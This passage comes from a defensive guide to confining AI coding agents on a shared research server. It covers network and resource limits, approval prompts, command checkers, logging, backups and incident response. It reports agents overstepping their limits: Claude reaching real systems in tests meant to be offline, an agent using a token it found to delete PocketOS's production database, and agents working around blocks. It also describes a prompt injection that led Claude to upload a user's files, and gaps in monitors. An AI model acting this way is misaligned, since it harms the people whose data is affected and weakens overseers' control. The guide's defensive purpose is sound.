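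On a cluster, a scheduler can enforce all of these limits together. The student requests one GPU, eight processor cores and 64 GB of memory for eight hours, and the scheduler ends the job when the time is up. On a laboratory server without a scheduler, Podman's `--timeout` option can kill the container after a set number of seconds, according to Debian's *timeout.md*. By default, a container runs until it exits or somebody stops it.

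### Which addresses the agent may contact

Egress control restricts the outside addresses or services that a program can contact. Usually, a firewall blocks all outgoing traffic except to a proxy, and the proxy accepts only domains on a list. The list should also apply to internal addresses, because an agent may be able to reach a colleague's notebook server over the laboratory's network.

Anthropic learned from a report about Cowork that a list of allowed domains permits more than it appears to. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own service, so its filter allowed that domain, but the service also accepts file uploads to any customer's account. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a stranger's key, and Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the stranger's account. The filter checked only the destination, so it let the upload through.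 Anthropic now describes an approved domain as a "capability grant" that covers every function reachable through it. It fixed this case with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token.

A group may approve GitHub so that agents can download code, but an agent that has a token with write access can also accidentally make unpublished results public or delete colleagues' branches. A local package mirror that only serves downloads gives agents less access than the whole internet or even a public package site. It is less convenient, though, because some installation scripts also fetch files from other sites, and these scripts will fail until somebody allows the site or downloads the files by hand.

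### Evaluations that were supposed to be offline

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its tests had been running with internet access that everyone assumed was blocked. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access.

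Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In the most serious, it extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by the time of its announcement hadn't noticed anything.

Fortune (2026) attributes the misconfiguration to Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, while Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew the connection was open. The same could easily happen in a laboratory if a student assumes the administrator has blocked network access and the administrator assumes the student's container blocks it.

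A later assessment by Anthropic adds a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the company found only in August, in transcripts that its July search had overlooked. In July Anthropic had largely accepted that Claude mistook the real systems for part of a simulation. It now thinks that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and that the models were reckless. Even so, Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

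A simple connection test before each run would probably have revealed the problem. Such a test might not have helped OpenAI, whose models attacked Hugging Face the same month. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes how the agent found an unexpected way out of an environment meant to be isolated. According to Anthropic, the agent used a previously unknown software flaw. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist interviewed by the magazine, thought OpenAI should probably have had no connection between the test environment and the outside world, though he acknowledged not knowing the details of the setup.

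Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now expects of organisations that run such tests. The test environment may contact only the model's own service, with the keys kept outside the environment, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. They should phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims, which can turn out to be false. They should also confirm that the task is possible, because agents that can't complete a task often look for a workaround.

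### A complete grant for the student's task

The student wants an environment that can run her training script. Suppose the server has 512 GB of memory and 64 processor cores. The harness and everything it runs go into one rootless Podman container, which the student starts herself.

| Grant | Reason | Cost in convenience |
|---|---|---|
| A separate account, `student-agent`, without sudo and outside the `docker` group | a mistake outside the container still can't reach her files or the root daemon | she copies files between two accounts |
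| Root inside the container, without access to Podman itself | the agent can install system packages but can't start a container with wider access | she builds the final image herself |
| A fresh clone of her code, writable | the original survives any mistake | she reviews the changes and merges them |
| One dataset, read-only, whose contents she may send to the model's provider | the script can read it and nobody can lose it | scripts that store processed data beside the original need a new path |
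| The private model, read-only, and no tokens | the agent has no credentials to misuse | she downloads the model beforehand |
| 64 GB of memory with no extra swap, 8 cores and 2,000 processes | one eighth of the memory and cores, to go with one of eight GPUs | large builds take longer, and some may fail |
| A 200 GB file system for the account | failed builds can't fill the system disk | the agent may run out of space halfway |
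| One free GPU | the colleague's four GPUs are out of reach | she can't test training on several GPUs |
| Eight hours (`--timeout=28800`) | a forgotten agent releases its GPU | anything it hasn't saved by then is lost |
| Network access only to a proxy, which reaches the package mirror and the model and adds the model's key | the agent can't publish anything or copy the key | other downloads fail until she arranges them |
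| No access to the host's GPU driver | a driver change affects all ten people | if the script needs a newer driver, she waits for the administrator |

The administrator has to prepare the server once. According to Rocky Linux, rootless Podman needs user namespaces and a range of user numbers for the account. The processor limit also needs the extra permission described above. The firewall rule should apply to everything `student-agent` runs, and it should be on the host so that root inside the container can't remove it. The proxy should run under a different account, because it holds the key.

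The student shouldn't use `--rm`, because it would delete the container when the time limit expired. She asks the agent to record each step that works in a recipe. She then reads the recipe and builds the image under the agent's account, with the same network restrictions, because the build can run any command the agent wrote.

Before the first session, she runs a short script as root inside the container. These attempts should all fail:

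- create a file in the dataset directory, and in any disk mounted below it;
- open a file in her own home directory;
- contact a public website directly, then through the proxy;
- connect to a colleague's notebook server;
- use more than 64 GB of memory.

The script should also list the GPUs and confirm that exactly one is visible. NERSC points out that the same restrictions need to apply to programs that an agent's commands start, such as build tools, so the script should start another program and repeat the file and network tests from there. Running a second container with a one-minute timeout shows whether the time limit works.

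She then checks that the agent can use what it is permitted to use, by having it reach the package mirror, open the dataset and run a small calculation on the GPU. If any of these fails, the agent may spend the night looking for a workaround. A kernel update, a new disk or a firewall change can alter any of these results, so she should run the tests at the start of every session.

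## Do approval prompts, written rules and command checks prevent damage?

The student's container limits what her agent can reach, but the agent can still damage anything it has permission to write to. Some work, such as upgrading the GPU driver, also has to happen on the host, where the container gives no protection. In both cases, research groups rely on controls on individual actions. Written instructions are the weakest, because an agent can ignore them. Approval prompts and command checks are stronger because they can stop a command before it runs, but they still let some harmful commands through.

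### Instructions in a file

An instruction file such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md` becomes part of the model's prompt, which can prevent mistakes caused by missing information. USC CARC's file gives the location of each file system, the storage quotas and the differences between login and compute nodes. But nothing checks the agent's commands against the file, and USC CARC describes it as "guidance rather than a hard stop".

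*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a rules file with a gate, a filter that blocks forbidden requests whatever the agent has read. Three coding agents worked with approval prompts off, on tasks that included temptations such as a destructive shortcut and a powerful access token left in the project. In 90 steps with the gate on, the agents attempted five forbidden requests, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate blocked all five. With no gate and a neutral file in place of the rules, forbidden requests reached the simulated service in 7 of 45 cases.

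Five attempts are too few to show whether the rules file helped. Dhuri also never tested the file without the gate at three of the four boundaries, because of an error in the run script. The one hint of an effect is that an agent used the stray token in all five runs without the file, but the token never reached the service in the five runs with it.

A rules file can also make an agent worse at its job. Dhuri's file had one rule to do exactly what the task asked and another to add protection against duplicate requests, which the tasks didn't call for. Codex followed the second rule, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The scores of the other three agents in this part of the study changed by less than 2.5 points. The laboratory should try its file on a few ordinary tasks before everyone's agents load it.

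### Approval prompts

An approval prompt pauses the agent's loop until the user allows or rejects a command. The harness enforces the answer, so the protection depends on the user's judgement. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved about 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. Most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them, so these rates alone don't prove that users are careless.

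The same post describes a more direct test. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

Anthropic blames approval fatigue, where people pay less attention to each prompt after seeing many. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because more than four in five testers missed the command even early on. Some may not have understood it, and none had a project of their own at risk.

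People did much better in Yan's (2026) study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. Participants without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, such as spending money or deleting something. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had requested. Yan's figures imply that participants who were asked to approve each action individually blocked about 60% of those seven. The session was short, and the actions were easier to understand than shell commands.

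One remedy is to reduce the number of prompts. Anthropic reports that adding a process sandbox to Claude Code cut them by 84%, because commands could run inside it without approval. The remaining prompts would mostly be for actions that need something outside the sandbox and deserve more attention. But even an attentive user sees only the text of a command. If the student approves `make clean`, she may not know which files it deletes.

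### Fixed lists of allowed and forbidden commands

A harness can compare each command with fixed rules that allow it, forbid it or require a prompt. These rules are fast and consistent, but they tend to become too broad because a tired user can stop the prompts by adding a rule. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command line had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic says that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The wording doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with rules.

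Writing rules in advance doesn't necessarily lead people to set firm limits. One group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. The share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than for people who judged every action separately. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the overreach when the prompt appeared.

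Rules that match text have a more basic problem, because the text of a command often doesn't show what it will do. Suppose the student forbids any `rm` command that contains `/data/runs`, where colleagues keep their results. An agent could still delete files there by accident in several ways:

- **Variables:** `rm -rf "$OUT"` contains only the variable's name. The shell inserts the path after the check has finished.
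- **Scripts:** `python cleanup.py` doesn't mention deletion at all, because the instructions are inside the file.
- **Links:** `rm -rf results/*` looks local, but `results` may be a link to `/data/runs`.

A longer list of forbidden words doesn't solve this. If the student forbids every `rm`, the agent can't remove its own temporary files, but a Python script can still delete everything.

### USC's three layers

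USC CARC combines written instructions, fixed rules and a program that inspects each action. The system is installed on the university's Discovery and Endeavour clusters for both Claude Code and Codex, and users don't have to set anything up.

The first layer is the instruction file, and the second is a list of fixed permission rules that forbid actions such as reading private SSH keys or writing to system files. Other actions require an approval prompt, and users can't switch the prompts off altogether. Root owns the settings files, so an ordinary user can't loosen the rules in the supported programs.

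The third layer is a hook, a small program that the harness runs before the agent's shell and file actions. It reads the command or path, then blocks the action, allows it or asks the user. It also records each answer in an audit log. The hook can take the situation into account, which a fixed list can't:

| Proposed action | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Start multi-processor training on a login node | blocks it and tells the agent to use the scheduler |
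| Run an ordinary Python script on a login node | asks the user once |
| Delete data in another group's project directory | blocks it |
| Submit a job | shows the user the job script first |
| Edit files or run routine Git commands | allows it |

Staff tested the hook with hundreds of artificial requests, without executing any of the commands, and it gave the expected answer each time. Then, during a maintenance period, they ran the agents through more than 60 real scenarios and adjusted the rules. This is more testing than a small laboratory is likely to do, but it can't show how the hook handles a command that nobody anticipated.

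USC CARC acknowledges that the managed settings don't control a separate copy of an agent that a user installs, and that a hard boundary for the whole cluster also needs network and credential controls. Purdue University used to publish similar settings for five harnesses and describe them as enforced. Purdue RCAC's *Harness Settings (Retired)* says the university withdrew them after testing because a system-wide file doesn't reliably control the harnesses that users install themselves.

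USC's approach still makes sense for preventing accidents, since most users have no reason to avoid an existing check that rarely interrupts them. But root ownership protects the settings and the hook only from agents without root access. On the laboratory's server, an agent with unrestricted sudo could edit both, and might do so simply because a rule was blocking its task.

### What a dedicated command checker catches

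Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built and measured a more elaborate checker for shell commands. It first rewrites the command in a standard form without running it. It then gives the command a risk score between 0 and 1 on each of four points: what kind of operation it performs, which paths it touches, whether it matches one of 139 known dangerous patterns, and how its parts fit together. For the paths, it expands `~`, follows links and treats writing as riskier than reading. The total is

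score = 0.3 × operation + 0.3 × paths + 0.3 × patterns + 0.1 × structure.

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and blocks one that scores 0.35 or more. For scores in between, it blocks the command if one piece of evidence is strong enough and otherwise lets a language model decide. For example, a command that arranged for another program to run later scored 0.6 for its operation and 0 for everything else. Its overall score was 0.18, so the decision went to the model, which blocked it.

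Liu and colleagues tested the checker on 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands. In a second test, a language model wrote 600 commands in response to requests for attacks, and the researchers used a sandbox to run the commands each checker allowed. The last column shows the share of the 600 that got past the checker and ran successfully.

| Checker | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands blocked | Attack commands that succeeded |
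|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 74.8% |
| 22 text patterns | 17.3% | 0% | 72.7% |
| A language model alone | 67.3% | 11.3% | 51.3% |
| CARE without its language model | 75.9% | 1.8% | 37.3% |
| CARE with its language model | 75.9% | 0.9% | 52.5% |

Simple patterns missed more than four in five dangerous commands. Adding a language model to CARE halved the false alarms but let more attacks through, because the model sometimes allowed commands that the fixed rules had flagged. The model had also written the attack commands, which may have made it less likely to flag them.

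Blocking a larger share of dangerous commands also means blocking more safe ones. When Liu and colleagues lowered CARE's first threshold from 0.15 to 0.10, it caught 96.8% of the dangerous commands but blocked 23.1% of the safe ones. Even at the usual setting, false alarms would far outnumber harmful commands in a laboratory where harm is rare. If agents ran 2,000 commands a day and one in 10,000 was harmful, CARE would block about 18 harmless commands a day, while a harmful one would occur about once every five days.

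These figures don't show how well CARE prevents accidents, because most of the dangerous commands came from collections of attack techniques. Accidents often come from ordinary commands with the wrong target. CARE also checks each command alone, without the user's request or the rest of the session, so it can't determine whether the student asked for a folder to be deleted, and it can miss harm that builds up over several commands.

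### How auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode adds some of this context through its classifier, which is a second language model. Anthropic describes the process as follows:

1. A separate check scans what the agent reads for planted instructions and adds a warning if it finds any.
2. Actions that only read or search files go ahead without review. So do actions covered by the user's own narrow rules, but auto mode ignores rules that would allow any Python program, for instance.
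3. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead.
4. Everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands.
5. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it examines the case again with step-by-step reasoning.
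6. If it still objects, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to take over. If the agent is running unattended, the harness ends the session.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. It also withholds command output, which may contain planted instructions. The classifier's default rules block mass deletions, switching off logs and interfering with jobs the agent didn't create, among other things.

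In March 2026 Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. It missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real overeager actions. If those 52 were a random sample, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might then overwrite the code's shared history. The request concerns that code but doesn't mention overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

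The problem is harder on a shared machine. If the student types "do whatever it takes to get the GPUs working", the classifier may reasonably conclude that she has agreed to a restart of the Docker daemon. But the restart also affects nine other people, and nothing in her conversation shows whether they agree. In *Ajar* (2026), a test of several defences for agents, auto mode allowed every action presented to it when the instruction was in the user's own message. So if a student pastes in a command from a forum without understanding it, auto mode may treat it as something she has authorised.

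### The case for making auto mode the default

In the study with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed, so having both review every command would have raised the total to just 943.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions manually, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a language model rated the harm and users chose their own mode, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work.

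Anthropic designed and published this research about its own product, and the company benefits when customers let agents work for longer. The experiment probably also favoured the classifier, because a clearly dangerous command that appears without warning is easier to judge than an overeager step towards something the user asked for. Most of the earlier misses were overeager steps of this kind.

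Commenting on Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. He wants more independent confirmation, especially of Anthropic's claim that auto mode stops planted instructions. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

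The study makes a good case for auto mode over prompts that people approve without reading, but it doesn't show that auto mode is better than an administrator who carefully checks a single driver upgrade. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and it describes auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a replacement for the sandbox.

### Running the command before approving it

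Another approach is to observe what a command does before deciding whether to keep the result. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the need for this with `make clean && make`, which clears out old build files and builds the program again. In one project, the `clean` step deletes only files that the next build will recreate, but in another it deletes the source code and the Git history. Reading the command doesn't reveal the difference, because each project defines its `clean` step in a separate file called the Makefile.

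Auto mode can also miss this when the Makefile was already in the project, because the file's contents appear only in command output, which the classifier doesn't receive. The classifier can read the contents if the agent wrote the file during the session.

Caper, a system by Wu and colleagues, saves a snapshot of the agent's container and then runs the command in the container with the network off. It records which files the command changes, which credentials it reads and which connections it attempts. A language model compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves them, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

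Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an apparently harmless tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Damage occurred in 7.8% of the tasks, compared with 35.3–94.1% for six existing systems, including CARE and auto mode. When the same tools were harmless, Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of the tasks. The researchers also built this benchmark. They ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so its result doesn't measure the product as Anthropic sells it.

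This method suits the student's work inside a container if the snapshot includes her bind mounts, which `docker commit` leaves out. The method can't make a driver upgrade on the host safe, because the upgrade affects colleagues as soon as it runs.

### Whose job is it?

A command to cancel job 48213 contains only the job number. The scheduler's records show who owns the job, but CARE doesn't check them. The auto mode classifier can't identify the owner either, even if the agent has just listed every job with its owner, because the classifier doesn't receive that list. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a query from one the agent made up.

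Auto mode has stopped some large mistakes of this kind. Inside Anthropic, Claude once tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of containers and to delete training jobs that were using hundreds of GPUs. The scale probably made the danger obvious. Smaller mistakes are probably harder to catch, because a command that cancels a colleague's job looks the same as one that cancels the student's own.

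The check therefore needs the missing fact before it allows or blocks a command. For example, Anthropic's classifier now receives the repository's current state before it evaluates some Git commands that could discard unsaved work. A hook on the laboratory's server could similarly look up owners.

| What the agent wants to stop or delete | What the command shows | Where the hook can find the owner |
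|---|---|---|
| A scheduled job | a number | the scheduler's job list |
| A running process | a number or program name | the kernel's process list |
| A Docker container | a name or identifier | nowhere, unless people label their containers |
| A file in a shared folder | a path, perhaps through a link | the file's owner, after following the link |

The hook can then block attempts to stop another person's job and prompt the student when it finds no owner. This is most useful if the agent has sudo, since the kernel already stops an ordinary account from killing other people's processes. Shared files need more care, because the owner may not be the only person who depends on them. If three colleagues are training on a dataset the student created, a hook that checks only ownership will let her agent delete it, because the file system lists her as the owner.

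## How is damage noticed, traced and undone?

When a harmful command gets past every check, the group has to find out what happened before it can repair anything. Suppose a colleague finds that the folder for his saved models is empty. The folder's modification time shows when its contents last changed, but Linux doesn't normally record who deleted a file.

An empty folder is easy to notice, but a dataset that an agent has shortened or altered may cause no error for months. The administrator can have the server send an alert when the GPU driver changes, the Docker daemon restarts or the space in use on a data disk suddenly falls. Comparing checksums (short codes calculated from files' contents) weekly also catches a changed file that still has the right name and size.

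### Why the trail often ends at root

The agent's commands run under the student's user ID, so most of the server's records look the same as if she had typed them. If the agent used the Docker daemon, the deletion is even harder to trace, because the container's processes may have deleted the files as root.

An agent with root access can also change or delete the logs on the server. It may do this without trying to hide anything, such as when it has to free disk space and old logs look like the least useful files on the machine.

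No single record covers everything:

| Record | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's transcript | the user's request, each command and the output the model received | what a script did internally, and output that the harness cut |
| sudo's log | who ran which command as root, when and from which folder | commands typed inside a root shell, and requests to the Docker daemon |
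| Kernel audit records | selected operations, with the process and user number | operations that no audit rule covers, and the reason for them |
| Docker's events | when containers, images and volumes appeared or disappeared | who asked for it, changes to files, and all but the latest 256 events |
| The scheduler's accounts | who submitted each job, and where and when it ran | the commands inside the job, and work outside the scheduler |

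Audit records are most useful for tracing commands run with sudo. The kernel gives each login session a login ID, which stays the same when the user switches to root. If the agent deletes a file with sudo, the record shows root acting in a session that the student opened. The Docker daemon starts without anyone logging in, so processes in its containers have no login ID. Rootless Podman containers normally keep the login ID of the person who started them.

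In the colleague's case, an audit rule for deletions in the data folder might show that root, with no login ID, removed the models at 02:14. Docker's events might show a container starting at 02:13, and the student's transcript might contain a `docker run` command from the same minute. The administrator needs all three records to connect the deletion to the student's agent, and the audit rule must already be in place when the deletion happens.

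Even a complete log may show nothing unusual. Anthropic points out that when a planted instruction leads an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request. An overeager deletion looks equally normal, and somebody has to read the transcript to tell whether the student asked for it.

### A separate account and a second machine

A separate account such as `student-agent` also makes tracing easier, because file ownership and the scheduler's accounting records distinguish the agent's work from the student's. It doesn't help trace actions taken through the Docker daemon, which acts as root whoever sends the request.

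The server should send its logs to another machine as it writes them. An agent with root could stop the transfer or add false entries, but without a login on the other machine it couldn't change the entries already there. The administrator could also treat a sudden gap in the logs as a sign to start looking.

The agent's transcript needs the same treatment, because it usually sits in the user's home directory, and an agent that deletes that directory may also delete the record of what it did. Under Aalto University's sample instructions, agents should report their commands, job numbers and generated files to the user. These reports make an investigation easier, but the agent writes them itself and may leave something out.

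### What a virtual machine hides

Stronger isolation can make an agent harder to monitor. Companies often run endpoint detection and response software, which watches the programs on a computer for suspicious behaviour. When corporate security teams evaluated Claude Cowork, they asked why this software couldn't monitor the agent's activity. Anthropic explains that the virtual machine that contained Claude also kept the monitoring software out. From the host, the virtual machine looks like one opaque process.

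Anthropic's current remedy is to let administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it admits is not live monitoring. On the laboratory's server, the host's audit records could show that the virtual machine had changed a shared folder, but not which command inside it made the change. gVisor has a similar drawback, because the host's kernel doesn't receive the program's original system calls. The kernel does receive them from a program in a rootless container, so the audit records are more detailed.

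The group could run a program inside the virtual machine that sends logs out continuously, but an agent with root there could turn it off. The group would still have the proxy's list of outgoing connections and the host's snapshots of the shared folder. For an agent running unchecked code, the virtual machine is still the better choice, because preventing damage to the host matters more than having detailed logs of it.

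### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Jer Crane, who reported the database deletion under the name lifeof_jer, is the founder of PocketOS, where it happened. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Crane was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 the agent was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software separate from the one customers use.

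The agent ran into a credential problem. Crane says it decided on its own to fix this by deleting a volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It searched for an API token and found one in an unrelated file. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. He says Railway never warned him that the token could also delete volumes.

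One request deleted the volume that held both the live database and the latest backups, in about nine seconds. The most recent copy Crane could recover was three months old, according to Information Age. Some rental companies couldn't find bookings for customers who were arriving to collect their cars, and Crane began to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane publicly contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway restored everything within half an hour of Cooper and Crane getting in touch, according to both men's statements in Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

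In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, its employee Abdelwahab writes that the company keeps off-site disaster backups for every customer, and that the agent's request had made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable. He doesn't specify which copy Railway used.

### Who was at fault?

Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. He had given the agent explicit safety rules, and he argued that these and Cursor's own safeguards had failed together. He considered Railway's failures arguably worse, because its system deleted live data without confirmation and affected every customer in the same position. Cooper attributed the deletion to a "rogue customer AI" with a token that allowed everything. Other people blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access, but he replied that he hadn't given it access and that the agent had found it.

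The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had broken the rules it was given. This account is weak evidence of why the agent acted because, as Live Science notes, a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation. Many reports nevertheless called it a confession. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) found no public response from Cursor or Anthropic.

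Crane's reply doesn't fully excuse him, because an agent can use any token in a file it can read. But he had little reason to expect that a token for web domains could delete a database. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process made the broadest kind of token the easiest to create. Railway's website already let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, but the older API that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that API.

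Railway was in the best position to prevent the loss, because a delay works no matter who sends the request or why. A confirmation step would help only if the agent couldn't complete it. Crane suggested asking a person to confirm by text message or email.

### Backups that the agent can't delete

Railway's new 48-hour delay applies to deleted volumes but apparently not to wiped ones, according to a reply in the forum thread *Production Data Loss*. A customer had asked for help there in May 2026 after accidentally replacing a database volume. Railway's *Backups* page still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway recommends separate exports of the database's contents to protect against the loss of a whole volume.

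**No credential the agent can reach should be able to delete the backups**, including tokens it might find as well as those the student gives it. Root on the laboratory's server can delete everything on the local disks, so a backup disk that stays connected to the server breaks this rule. It is better to have a backup machine log in to the server and copy the files, while the server holds no credentials for the backup machine.

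Some storage services build in this separation. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes copies that the service stores independently of the original volume, with an option to prevent their deletion. But in 2024 Google Cloud mistakenly deleted the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, including copies in another region. UniSuper had kept backups elsewhere, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra*.

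Each kind of copy leaves something out:

| Copy | What it restores well | What it doesn't restore |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot on the same disk | files that someone deleted or changed recently | anything, if the disk fails or root deletes the snapshot |
| Backup on another machine | most files, even if the server is lost | work since the last backup, and folders left out to save space |
| Version control with a remote copy | committed code and its history | uncommitted changes, most datasets and models, and system settings |

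None of these normally brings back a training run that was in progress. The colleague has to restart it from a checkpoint, if one survives.

A snapshot preserves the state of a file system at one moment. It is quick to create and initially takes almost no extra space, because it shares unchanged data with the live files. For the same reason, deleting a large file doesn't free its space while a snapshot still contains it. An agent with root might therefore delete 300 GB, find the disk as full as before, and then delete the snapshots too.

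On a shared disk, restoring a whole snapshot would also undo everything the other nine people have done since it was taken. The administrator should open the snapshot separately and copy out only the missing files. Railway takes a similar precaution. When a customer restores a backup to a new volume, Railway disconnects the old volume but keeps it.

Backups also have to reach back to before the damage. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. If an agent damages a dataset on 1 October and nobody notices until 11 October, every remaining daily backup contains the damaged version. A weekly backup would still have the good version, but it could be missing up to a week of work done before the damage.

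Scratch storage, where researchers keep their largest working files, often isn't backed up. Aalto warns that this is the case on its cluster. Recovering deleted files directly from a disk is unreliable, especially on solid-state drives. The file system signals to the drive which space is free, either immediately or in a regular task, and the drive may then erase the old data.

A backup system can fail without anyone noticing until they need it. In October 2026, unnamed sources claimed that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, the broadcaster instead blamed "the human factor", and the programme director blamed a failed backup system. The raw footage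 survived, but people have to redo several hundred days of work. Whoever deleted the files, a trial restoration might have revealed the backup failure beforehand. The laboratory should restore a few files every month and check that they open.

### What to do after an incident

The steps below assume that the student's agent has damaged shared files on the laboratory's server.

1. **Stop the agent and its containers.** Stop the harness first so that it can't issue another command, then its remaining processes and containers. Turn off automatic restarts and any scheduled jobs it created. Don't delete the containers or reboot the server yet. A deleted file remains on a local disk while a running program has it open, and root may still be able to copy it. If there is no backup, also stop other programs from writing to the disk and suspend the task that reports free space to a solid-state drive.
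2. **Preserve the logs.** Copy the transcript, system logs, container logs and Docker's events to another machine. Docker's events come first because new ones push out the old. Keep the copies where no agent will read them by accident. When Anthropic's staff shared a working malicious prompt on Slack, someone realised that internal agents read those messages too.
3. **Revoke credentials.** Replace every token and key the agent could read, including those it had no reason to use. If it had root, this covers colleagues' credentials on the server as well. Deleting a token from the disk doesn't revoke it. If the student was in the `docker` group, remove her and end her existing sessions, which would otherwise keep their access.
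4. **Warn the other users.** Tell them when the agent was active and which folders it may have changed. Ask them to pause jobs that use those folders and not to clean anything up. They may also recognise missing or altered files that the administrator would overlook.
5. **Compare the server with a known state.** Use the lists from before the session, a snapshot or a backup. Searching for recently modified files isn't enough, because a deleted file no longer appears and some programs preserve old modification times when they copy.
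6. **Choose between repair and rebuilding.** Repair means reversing each known change. Rebuilding means reinstalling the operating system and restoring settings and data from before the incident.

The agent that caused the damage shouldn't carry out the repair. Abdelwahab observes that an agent tends to continue after a mistake and sometimes makes things worse while trying to correct it. A new agent can still help search the logs or piece files together, as Codex did for Guillemot, if it works on copies and can't change the server.

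### Why root access favours rebuilding

If the agent had only an ordinary account, the administrator can limit the search to files and services that the account could change. Restoring a project folder and checking the student's settings may be enough.

An agent with root could have changed anything on the server, including the logs, the list of installed packages and the programs the administrator uses to inspect them. After an accident, the agent is unlikely to have hidden its changes deliberately, but unrecorded changes are common. For example, a package's installation script can edit a dozen system files while the transcript contains only the command that installed the package. The administrator can therefore reverse every recorded change and still not know what state the server is in.

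Repair is still reasonable when the agent's root access was narrow and another machine has a complete log of what it did as root. For example, reinstalling the operating system would be excessive if a sudo rule allowed the agent only to restart one notebook server. Rebuilding is safer if the agent had an unrestricted root shell for six hours, or if part of the log is missing.

Rebuilding might take the laboratory's server out of use for a day or two. The work goes much faster if the group keeps its setup in a script under version control, with a copy elsewhere. The administrator can keep the large datasets on the data disk if their checksums match a list made before the incident, which avoids copying several terabytes. Home directories need closer checking, because a start-up file that the agent edited there would run again on the new system.
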